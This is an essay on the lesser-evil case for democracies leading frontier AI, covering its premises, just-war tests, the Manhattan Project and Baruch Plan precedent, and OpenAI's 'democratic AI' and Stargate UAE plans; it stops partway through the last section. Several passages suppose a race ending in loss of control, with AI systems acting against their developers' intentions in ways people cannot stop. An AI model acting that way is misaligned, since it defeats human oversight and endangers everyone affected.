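# The lesser-evil argument for democratic leadership in AI

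## What the argument says and what it would have to prove

The lesser-evil argument for democratic leadership in AI is that democracies should lead in building the most capable AI systems because the likely alternative, control by authoritarian governments, is worse. An authoritarian government here means one that citizens cannot remove through free elections and that independent courts and media do not effectively check. In practice the argument concerns the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). The executives, officials and strategists who make the argument are mostly in the United States.

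Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company behind the Claude models, has the plainest version of the argument: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI but still insisted that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Few people would dispute that a government has reason to prefer leading to following. The disagreement is about what being the better of two candidates justifies. It might give a country or company only a good reason to try to lead. It might also permit them to put other people at risk in the process, or even give them a right to lead that others should accept.

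Arguments about AI leadership soon turn to compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. Firms in the United States and allied countries make the best chips and the machines that produce them, which gives the US government a means of control that it lacks over talent or data. Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models abroad, and the United States imposed sweeping ones on China in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links them to a change of focus in American policy, from the misuse of advanced AI by anyone to its misuse by China in particular. According to Anthropic, some Chinese companies still obtain American computing power by smuggling chips, and others by renting time in data centres in South-East Asia. The controls do not reach these rentals because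 US law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use.

A lead is how far one side's best models are ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. In Stanford FSI's 2026 interview *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic estimated the American lead at six to nine months. Chhabra thought it would be closer to eighteen if Chinese developers stopped distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' outputs). Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. These figures come from a company that competes with the Chinese labs, and they cover only model capability. A country with better models can still be behind in putting AI to use.

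### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon.
2. Whoever leads in building it will gain great power over others.
3. Authoritarian leadership would be much worse than democratic leadership.
4. Trying to lead makes the worse outcome less likely.
5. No better option is available.

The first premise combines a forecast with a claim about inevitability. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) bases the forecast on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power. If the pattern holds for another year or two, Amodei expects the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The inevitability claim matters more to the argument but gets less attention. If China would slow down in response to American restraint, then "someone will build it" is true partly because of the race,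 so it cannot be an independent reason for racing.

Anthropic supports the second premise with the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026 that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had reached that level first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, how long it lasts, and how a small edge in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances matter too. The Mythos example does not settle this, since it shows a temporary advantage in one field. Anthropic's better answer is that leads compound, because more compute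 allows more experiments, the experiments yield better methods, and the resulting models help to build their successors. If that is right, a lead of months could become decisive, but this is a prediction about a process that has only just begun.

The third premise has the strongest evidence, at least for repression at home. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and the people they rely on sometimes refuse. Anthropic fears that powerful AI will remove this dependence. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications to control ethnic minorities. But the first victims of such repression are Chinese citizens. To show that a Chinese lead would be much worse for Brazilians or Kenyans, a defender of the argument also needs evidence about how China would behave abroad,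 and Anthropic cites hacking and the sale of surveillance tools to other autocrats. The defender must also compare China with democracies as they would actually behave with this much power.

The fourth premise is about trying to lead, which is different from leading. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei explained why he worries about races and yet supports export controls. If the two countries are neck and neck at every stage, he argued, it makes sense for both to keep pushing because the economic and military value is so great. On this view, a clear lead gives the leader room to be careful. But trying to open a clear lead may produce a neck-and-neck race instead. Amodei concedes a similar point about companies, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, accuses Anthropic of "unfounded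 confidence" on such points.

Defenders often present the fifth premise as a choice between two futures. Chhabra (2025) told US senators that either democratic or authoritarian values would set the standard for AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that there was no third option. The serious argument for the premise is that a pause would be hard to verify. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's explanation that developers can hide a training run far more easily than an army can hide a missile silo, and that whoever quietly continues while others pause may take the lead. This shows that a treaty would be hard to enforce, but a treaty is not the only alternative to seeking a commanding lead. Bauschard wants democracies to keep only enough capability to deter and defend. In *We Must Pace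 the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, together with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The question is therefore which mix of competing, slowing and negotiating does the least harm.

### Three conclusions of rising strength

People draw at least three conclusions from these premises. The weakest is that leading is prudent for democracies, meaning that it serves their own interests or security. A stronger conclusion is that democracies are morally permitted to lead even if the effort harms or endangers others. The strongest is that they have a legitimate right to lead. Legitimacy here means a right to make decisions for others, which gives them reason to accept those decisions or at least not to obstruct them.

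Prudence and moral permission draw on the same five premises but require different versions of them.

| Premise | To show that leading is prudent | To show that leading is permitted despite harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI is coming | Rivals will probably build it | Rivals would build it even if democracies held back |
| 2. Leaders gain power | A rival's lead would endanger the country itself | A lead brings power over people in many countries |
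| 3. Authoritarian leadership is worse | Worse for the country's own citizens | Much worse for people in general, foreigners included |
| 4. Trying to lead helps | The effort lowers the country's own risk | The effort lowers the total risk, counting the risks it creates |
| 5. No better option | Nothing else serves the country as well | Nothing else averts the threat at a lower cost to others |

The standard in the middle column is low enough that a Chinese official could meet it too. Beijing has its own reasons to fear a rival's lead, so if the premises make it prudent for Washington to try to stay ahead, similar premises make it prudent for Beijing to try to catch up. A prudential case gives nobody else a reason to stop competing. To meet the standard in the right-hand column, a defender has to count everyone's interests, including those of people who live under neither government and would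 also suffer if a hurried developer lost control of its systems.

Even complete success there would not establish the third conclusion. Suppose the United States does no wrong by leading, because its leadership prevents something much worse. It would not follow that Indians or Brazilians must obey American rules about AI, or that they do wrong if they build a rival system or buy Chinese chips. Getting from "we may do this" to "you should accept it" requires a further premise about authority. The premise might be that the people affected authorised the leader, that they had a fair part in making the rules, or that a large enough advantage over the alternative confers authority by itself. Theories of legitimacy disagree about which of these would be enough.

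Two recent critics address this gap. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) focuses on people outside the coalition. He argues that rules are legitimate only if the people who are supposed to follow them helped write them, and notes that Amodei's plan mentions developing countries once, as recipients of benefits. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Garrison Lovely (2026) focuses on people inside the democracies, and writes of the project of replacing human workers with machines, "No one voted for this." A defender can answer Lovely by pointing out that elected legislatures may regulate or stop AI companies whenever they choose, and that Amodei has asked them to regulate. Ryan's objection is harder to answer because people outside the coalition, such as Nigerians, have no vote in United States elections.

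### Permission to harm for the sake of a lesser evil

The second conclusion is a lesser-evil justification, a moral permission to do something harmful because it prevents a much greater harm. Helen Frowe and Jonathan Parry, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), illustrate it with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. An engineer can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Many people think the engineer may do so. But the workman has done nothing to lose the right not to be killed, so according to Frowe and Parry, the good achieved must substantially exceed the harm done. Many also think people harmed in this way are owed compensation. Some philosophers add, more controversially, that the victims may fight back.

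Frowe and Parry contrast lesser-evil justification with liability. A man who tries to murder someone out of jealousy has no right against the force that stops him, no complaint afterwards and no claim to compensation. The distinction matters for AI because defenders of the argument sometimes write as if a race would endanger only the Chinese Communist Party, which they might regard as liable. It would also endanger Chinese engineers and patients, and billions of people with no part in the rivalry. Endangering them could be justified only as a lesser evil, and that justification carries heavier demands.

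In *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018), Frowe argues that someone who has a lesser-evil justification for harming is ordinarily required to act on it, unless doing so would require too great a sacrifice from the agent or violate somebody's rights. Her reasoning is that these are rescue cases, and people generally have a duty to rescue. Most non-consequentialists think the engineer may turn the trolley but need not. One defence of their view is that the reasons on each side are so different in kind that they balance only roughly, so adding a sixth person to the five would not make one side outweigh the other. If Frowe is right, democracies that met the conditions would have a duty to lead, not merely permission to. The third conclusion still would not follow, because a duty to rescue people does not confer authority over them.

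The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a backpacker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone agrees that the backpacker may do this, but nobody thinks the backpacker now owns the cabin, or may change the locks or charge the next hiker for a bed. A second hiker caught in the same storm would have an equally good claim to shelter there.

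The law treats necessity similarly. In national park areas in Alaska, a federal regulation (*36 C.F.R. § 13.124*) allows anyone to use certain official and public cabins when life is in danger, but requires them to report the use as soon as practicable. In the American case *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (summarised by Casebriefs), a crew tried to save their ship by keeping it tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court accepted that necessity can sometimes require using another's property, but still held that the dock's owners were entitled to payment.

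The comparison with the backpacker makes the defender's case look stronger than it is. The backpacker can see the storm, whereas authoritarian domination through AI is a forecast. The backpacker can also pay for the furniture later, but if a race ends in loss of control, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop, there may be nobody left to give or receive compensation.

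### Six tests

Philosophers of war have worked out the conditions for lesser-evil reasoning in most detail. Seth Lazar's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on war lists the six traditional conditions for going to war: just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, reasonable prospects of success, proportionality and last resort. Lazar thinks only two are strictly required: proportionality, which compares the act with doing nothing about the threat, and necessity, which compares it with every other way of dealing with the threat and includes last resort. *Proportionality and Necessity* (Hurka 2008) describes a stricter tradition, in which a war with the best overall outcome can still be wrong if it lacks a just cause or if no competent authority declared it. Lazar treats fighting without authorisation as a further wrong to weigh, and thinks democracies have somewhat wider rights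 to fight because their citizens are more likely to have authorised them to do so. That helps the case for democratic leadership a little, though the authorisation comes only from a state's own people.

The conditions apply to building an AI model to the extent that it does or risks harm, though it is not an act of war and most of the harm at issue is potential. Adapting them to AI and adding two about what happens afterwards gives six tests.

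1. The threat is real. Authoritarian leadership must be likely enough, and bad enough, to justify harming or endangering people in advance of it. In *Last Resort and Proportionality*, a chapter in a handbook on the ethics of war, the starting point is that only a great evil can supply a just cause.

2. The act reduces it. Good intentions do not count here. Lazar allows that a preventive war could in principle be justified long before an enemy attacks, but warns that people almost always overestimate what force will achieve and overlook its side effects, as they did in Iraq in 2003.

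3. No less harmful option exists. The options may include other people's. *Necessity and Other-Defence* discusses a victim who can stop an attacker only by killing, while a bystander could stop the same attacker with a minor injury. If the bystander is willing, the killing is unnecessary and therefore wrong. If the victim cannot know that help will come, the killing may be permissible on the evidence. By the same reasoning, a company cannot justify a dangerous race if governments would deal with the threat more safely, but it may have a case if it has good reason to doubt that they will.

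4. The harm prevented greatly outweighs the harm done. Since nobody knows the outcome in advance, both sides of the comparison are expected harms, in which each possible harm counts in proportion to its probability.

5. The permission ends when the threat ends. Moellendorf (2015), in *Ending Wars*, argues that whether a state may go on fighting does not depend on whether it was right to start. The backpacker must leave when the sky clears. Anthropic's position sits awkwardly with this test, because its paper rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest. A permission tied to a contest without an end could last indefinitely.

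6. Duties remain to those harmed. Frowe (2021), in *The ethics of war*, holds that people who suffer justified harm in war still suffer an injustice, and that somebody plausibly owes them compensation. Eggert (2024), in *Compensating beneficiaries*, extends this to people whom the harmful act leaves better off overall, such as a civilian whom an intervention both injures and saves from massacre. A leading country could not, then, discharge its debts simply by pointing out that everyone gained from its AI.

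The fourth test requires racing to prevent much more expected harm than it adds, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would require only that it prevent more. Let *p* be the chance of authoritarian domination if democracies hold back, *q* the chance if they race, and *H* the harm domination would do. Let *r* be the extra chance of loss of control that racing creates, and *L* the harm of that. Leaving other harms aside, racing passes only if (*p* − *q*) × *H* is much larger than *r* × *L*. Suppose, for illustration, that racing cuts the chance of domination from 20 to 10 per cent, adds 2 percentage points to the chance of loss of control, and the two disasters are equally bad. Racing then prevents five times as much expected harm as it adds. If it added 8 points instead, it would still prevent more harm than it added, by 10 to 8, but that is hardly the substantial disparity that Frowe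 and Parry describe. Nobody knows the real values, and defenders and critics of the argument often disagree mainly about them.

### Arendt's objection

The German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt distrusted lesser-evil reasoning in general. In her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she summarized the argument that a person faced with two evils has a duty to choose the lesser, and that refusing to choose is irresponsible. The argument's political weakness, she wrote, is that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". She also observed that totalitarian governments deliberately used the acceptance of lesser evils to accustom officials and the public to evil itself.

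The standard reply is that refusing to choose also harms people. An engineer who walks away from the switch leaves five people to die, and a decent official who resigns may be replaced by a cruel one. If the first three premises are true, democracies that stayed out of AI to avoid doing wrong themselves would leave dissidents in many countries to face a police force that never tires or disobeys. Frowe makes a stricter version of this argument, in which there is a duty to rescue.

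The reply works against a rule of always refusing, but it doesn't answer the point about forgetting, because people can forget the harm done by a correct choice. That point may not fully apply here, though. Arendt was writing about people who served a criminal regime and told themselves they were softening it, whereas a democracy competing with a foreign rival has opposition parties and newspapers to remind it of what it is doing. Her objection is a better reason to keep checking the fifth and sixth tests than to abstain.

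In September 2026, Amodei wrote in the same sentence that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers and that building it too fast is reckless. In the favourable scenario of Anthropic's May 2026 paper, American AI is the backbone of the world economy and the American lead keeps growing. The scenario mentions no one outside the authoritarian camp who is worse off because of that lead.

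## The atomic bomb: building it before Germany, 1939–1946

The lesser-evil argument has one precedent whose outcome is known. The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, recruited many scientists who disliked the idea of the weapon. They worked on it because they feared Nazi Germany would otherwise get it first.

### The fear of a German bomb

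Scientists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had helped to write, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make bombs so powerful that one carried by boat could destroy a whole port. Einstein (1939) ended by pointing out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium research. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Einstein and Szilard wanted Roosevelt to appoint someone to liaise with the physicists and, less directly, to find money for their work.

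The evidence for a German bomb effort was thin, but the inference was reasonable. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* recounts that Germany started a uranium programme in April 1939, and that by October 1940 its reactor experiments were comparable to the American ones. Germany then fell behind. A physicist's error led the Germans to rule out graphite for their reactors, which left them dependent on expensive heavy water, and by mid-1941 they doubted that any atomic weapon was feasible. For most of the Manhattan Project, the Allies did not know that Germany had largely dropped out of the race.

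Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who began work on the bomb in Britain, came to accept the reason for building it despite disliking the weapon. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled thinking of the bomb in February 1939 and trying to push it out of his mind, because he believed scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists might not share his scruples and that a Nazi victory would endanger the ideals of science too. The invasion of Poland convinced him to go ahead. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that they could threaten retaliation if Hitler used one. "We needed the bomb so that it would not be used," he wrote in Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* (1996).

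This justification covered having the bomb for as long as Germany might get one, but not dropping it on a country that had none.

### What happened when the German threat faded

The Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence team, followed the armies across Europe looking for German atomic research. At the University of Strasbourg in late November 1944, it found strong evidence that the German programme had never got beyond research and development. The last fears of a Nazi bomb ended in April 1945, when the Allies captured most of the German uranium. Germany surrendered in May.

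By then Rotblat had left. He had joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944 and soon saw that even the Americans, with their resources intact, needed an enormous effort to make a bomb, so Germany was unlikely to manage it. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarking over dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then allies, and thousands of them were dying every day on the Eastern Front. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, from 1989, he dated his decision to October 1944, when the head of the British team passed on intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. The New York Review of Books instead attributes his decision to the Strasbourg findings, which came a month later. In both accounts, he asked to leave because his reason for being there had gone. He sailed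 for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers, who had compiled a false dossier accusing him of spying, forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

Rotblat appears to have been the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Those who stayed most often told him that they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most had no moral scruples about it. His account relies on his memory of his colleagues forty years later, though he admitted that he might do the same again in a similar situation.

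In April 1945, Groves wrote in a background paper for President Truman, "The target is and was always expected to be Japan" (quoted in Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. On that view, scientists like Szilard, who first urged the project and later opposed using the bomb, held the same position throughout while the project's goal changed. If Groves was right, the leadership's purpose had never matched the scientists'. Either way, the people who had accepted the German justification had no power to stop the project when that justification no longer applied.

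### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Some of the project's scientists tried to limit what the government did with the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of seven at its Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent a report to Washington. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that fear of a German bomb had been the compelling reason for building one so fast. They advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. They thought the United States might still use the bomb afterwards if those nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

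Much of their case concerned how long an American lead could last. Secrecy would not preserve it, since scientists elsewhere understood the basic physics. Control of uranium would not either, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. A bigger stockpile would be little protection against a surprise attack. The committee guessed that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. According to Houghton, American intelligence, scientists and political leaders had mostly expected it no earlier than 1953.

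Franck carried the report to Washington himself, but an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him that Stimson was away. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) also describes a covering note by the physicist Arthur Compton, who objected that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would save. He added that unless the United States used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would be like. A panel of four leading scientists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, then reported that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. These were serious replies, but they concerned how to defeat Japan, and Japan was not the danger that had persuaded many of the scientists to build the bomb.

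Szilard and 69 co-signers made the change of purpose explicit in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), writing in July that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States but that Germany's defeat had averted this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. They argued that the American lead brought with it an "obligation of restraint".

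Truman never saw the petition. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves insisted that it go through official channels and waited until August to forward it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it as secret. The Chicago scientists were more divided than the petition might suggest. *Unexpected Opposition* reports a poll in which 15 per cent wanted the most effective military use of the bomb, while 46 per cent preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender.

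If a permission ends when the threat behind it ends, the German justification for the bomb expired sometime between November 1944 and May 1945. Continuing through the winter was defensible, because the evidence that the threat had ended was strong but not conclusive, and Rotblat himself had worried that the Germans might find a shortcut. After Germany's surrender, the project needed a different justification. Deterring Japan was not an adequate one, because Japanese experts had concluded in 1943 that a bomb might take them ten years or more, and little research followed. The remaining argument about Japan was that the bomb would end the war sooner and with fewer deaths. That is a separate lesser-evil argument, and historians still dispute whether it was sound.

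The other candidate was the Soviet Union. A defender could say that Groves had seen the next threat early. Stalin's government was authoritarian, its spies had known about the British bomb project from the beginning, and its scientists were capable of building a bomb. A new threat can justify continuing work that the old one no longer justifies, but someone has to make a new case that includes the new risks. Groves made his remark at a private dinner, so the scientists who had joined to stop Hitler had no chance to accept or reject it as the purpose of their work.

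### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years, and in 1946 it offered to give them up. In March, a government committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by Oppenheimer, had proposed that an international body control the dangerous parts of atomic energy. Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman, to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch made it tougher, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

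In the speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch called for an authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, inspect and license the rest, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. The order of events was crucial. Countries would first agree on a system of control, get it working effectively and set punishments for violations. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over all its technical knowledge.

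Baruch also wanted to remove the veto on atomic matters only. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five great powers agreed, so any of the five could block its own punishment. Baruch's reasoning was sound, since rules offer little security if the country most likely to break them can suspend them. But without a veto, the Soviet Union would have to accept majority decisions in a body where it expected to be outvoted. According to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which tells the story from the Soviet side, the majority "clearly belonged to the United States".

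Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that reversed the sequence. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021) describes a convention that would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy all finished and unfinished ones within three months. The plan was open to criticism on verification, as a Soviet scientific adviser complained in October. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that Stalin agreed in November to add permanent inspection bodies, but only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

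Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. If Baruch's plan had broken down halfway, the Soviet Union would already have opened its mines and laboratories to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. If Gromyko's plan had broken down, the United States would already have destroyed its bombs, with no reliable way to check for Soviet ones, while American forces were leaving Europe and Soviet troops were staying.

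On 31 December 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could not take effect, and by early 1947 it had failed.

Soviet bad faith is one explanation for the failure to agree on international control. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. If so, no American offer would have worked. But Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly called the plan a way to preserve the American monopoly. Some evidence supports this suspicion. Stimson wrote in his diary in May 1945 that the bomb could be a "master card" in diplomacy,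 and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control.

Franck's committee had also predicted that a country that secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly released it would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. Hiroshima sped up the Soviet programme, but mistrust between the two governments was already growing before the bombing. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, so a fairer offer might have failed as well.

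Still, the offer's weakness matters for the lesser-evil argument. The United States was plainly the better of the two powers by the standard of free elections and independent courts, and most of the commission accepted its plan. Neither fact gave Stalin a reason to accept an arrangement in which his rival disarmed last. In 2024, Amodei proposed an entente in which democracies would gain a decisive lead in AI and then offer others its benefits with conditions. That proposal could meet the same resistance in Beijing.

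### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments owned and paid for the early atomic programmes, so Truman could offer to hand over American plants and stop production. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a president who wanted to make a similar offer would first have to gain control over those companies. AI is also a commercial technology in wide use, whereas the economic value of atomic energy was still unclear in 1946. An atomic authority on Baruch's model could leave most of the economy alone, but an authority that managed every potentially dangerous use of AI could not.

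AI is also easier to copy. Soviet spies obtained the exact dimensions of the Nagasaki bomb, but the Soviet Union still took until 1949 to build its own. An AI developer can narrow a gap much faster by distilling a rival's models, so a lead in AI may give less bargaining power than the American nuclear monopoly did. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that verification also looks harder for AI, because inspectors can follow uranium from the mine with relatively little disruption to industry. But AI research is more public than wartime physics was, so democracies are less likely to spend years racing a rival that has quietly given up.

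For Rotblat's reasoning, the most important difference between an atomic bomb and AI is that a bomb does not act on its own. His plan to build a weapon and keep it unused depended on the weapon staying under its owners' control. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI accidents to be harder to manage than accidents with bombs or power plants, because AI systems can adapt. A democracy that built a dangerous AI system purely as a deterrent could lose control of it without deciding to use it.

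## OpenAI's call for "democratic AI" and its data centre in the United Arab Emirates

In July 2024 Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI makes ChatGPT, urged the United States to keep its lead in AI. His Washington Post article, *Who will control the future of AI?*, describes two possible futures and states that "there is no third option." In one, the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and give others access to the technology. In the other, governments or movements that do not share their values use AI to entrench and extend their own power.

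Altman predicted that authoritarian governments, if they took the lead in AI, would keep most of its scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves. He also expected them to force American and other companies to hand over users' data, find new ways of spying on their own citizens, and build cyberweapons to use against other countries. The predictions about spying and hacking extend what China already does. The prediction about hoarding benefits looks weaker. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that, according to The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"*, rivalled American systems, although it followed Beijing's censorship rules. A defender could reply that a country gains by giving its models away while it is behind, and may stop once it is ahead.

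Altman ended the article by writing that the nations and technologists who have a lead also have a responsibility to choose the democratic path now. That goes further than saying that they are permitted to lead, and he presumably counted his own company among the technologists.

### Four policies and who gains from them

Altman asked for four things. American companies, with government help, would improve their security so that hackers could not steal training data or model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Public-private partnerships would build many more data centres and power plants. Washington would set clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, including which chips, data and code could go into data centres abroad. Finally, countries would find new ways to agree on norms for AI, with a role for poorer countries and a continuing dialogue with China.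 Altman's possible models for this were the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names.

The first three policies would help OpenAI even if China had no AI industry. The government would help protect the company's trade secrets, support the construction of data centres it needs, and clarify where it could sell. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* quotes Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, who thought Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", as every emerging technology sector does. It also quotes the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from AI companies but not about AI companies taking it from the people who created it. The fourth policy is less obviously self-serving, since an international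 inspectorate would presumably inspect OpenAI too.

Altman has an interest in this argument as the chief executive of an AI developer, but he can still be right. Readers can check much of his case, because the evidence about Chinese surveillance and hacking does not come from OpenAI. His interest matters more where they have to take his word for something. It matters most for what he left out, such as the option of slower development, which he had little reason to mention.

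### Is there a third option?

The phrase "no third option" conflates who will lead with what the United States should do. Even if only the United States or China could lead, an American government could still choose how quickly to pursue the lead, and whether to do so with or without an agreement with Beijing.

Altman's two futures leave out at least four possibilities. The United States and China could agree to limit what each of them builds. International institutions could write rules for AI and check that developers follow them. Several rival centres, such as Europe and India, could develop strong systems, so that nobody has a decisive lead. Developers could also slow down.

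Altman already concedes part of this in his fourth policy, because an agency like the IAEA would need China as a member to be of much use. He went further in a later speech in New Delhi. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he again proposed such an agency and warned that "centralization of this technology in one company or country could lead to ruin". If he is right, it would also be dangerous for the United States alone to control the best AI. But Altman may have meant only that AI should be widely available, which is compatible with American leadership.

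There is a good case that none of the four is really available. Joint limits would be hard to verify and, as with the Baruch Plan, each side would want the other to take the first risk. Institutions exist mostly on paper so far. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, more than 85 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration at the New Delhi summit.

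Rival centres need money on a scale that few governments have offered. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* that in October 2026 OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from investors in a single round, while Europe had committed only about €1 billion of its €30 billion AI programme. Slower development has a different difficulty, because a side that slows down alone will soon lose a lead of only a few months.

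This case shows that no single alternative could replace competition soon, but each may still be useful as a supplement. A third outcome with even a modest chance of success can change whether a race is worth its risks. A president who accepts that no such outcome exists has little reason to try to create one.

### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers "democratic AI" to foreign governments. The company helps a country build data centres on its own territory, provides its citizens with a customised ChatGPT, and sets up a fund for local start-ups with both local money and its own. In return, the country invests in Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank had announced with President Trump that January. OpenAI wanted to start with ten such partnerships.

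OpenAI (2025) defined democratic AI as AI whose development and use protect long-standing democratic principles. It gave three examples: users decide for themselves what they do with AI, governments do not use it "to amass control", and companies compete in an open market. The definition does not depend on where a developer is based, so a Brazilian or even a Chinese company could in principle meet it.

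The programme focuses much more on America than the definition does. OpenAI's paper on its security approach lists three guiding principles: extending American and company leadership in the technology, building an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. The day after the launch, Altman told US senators that "we want the whole world on the US stack", meaning American chips at the bottom and services such as ChatGPT at the top. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, quotes this testimony and asks whether the plan would serve democratic ideals or merely export Silicon Valley's business model. Wanting free competition is in some tension with wanting every country to use one country's products, though Altman could answer that American companies should win those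 customers by competing.

The commercial motive is as plain here as it was in the 2024 article. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that global expansion would be one key to making OpenAI's enormous investments pay off. The strategic case and the sales plan both support the same course of action, so it is hard to tell from the company's conduct which it would follow if they conflicted.

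### Stargate UAE

The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies on the Persian Gulf. In May 2025, a week after Trump visited the country, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE with Oracle, SoftBank, the chip designer Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco and G42, an Emirati AI company. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a cluster in Abu Dhabi that will draw one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, according to SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate sites in the United States and to make ChatGPT available nationwide.

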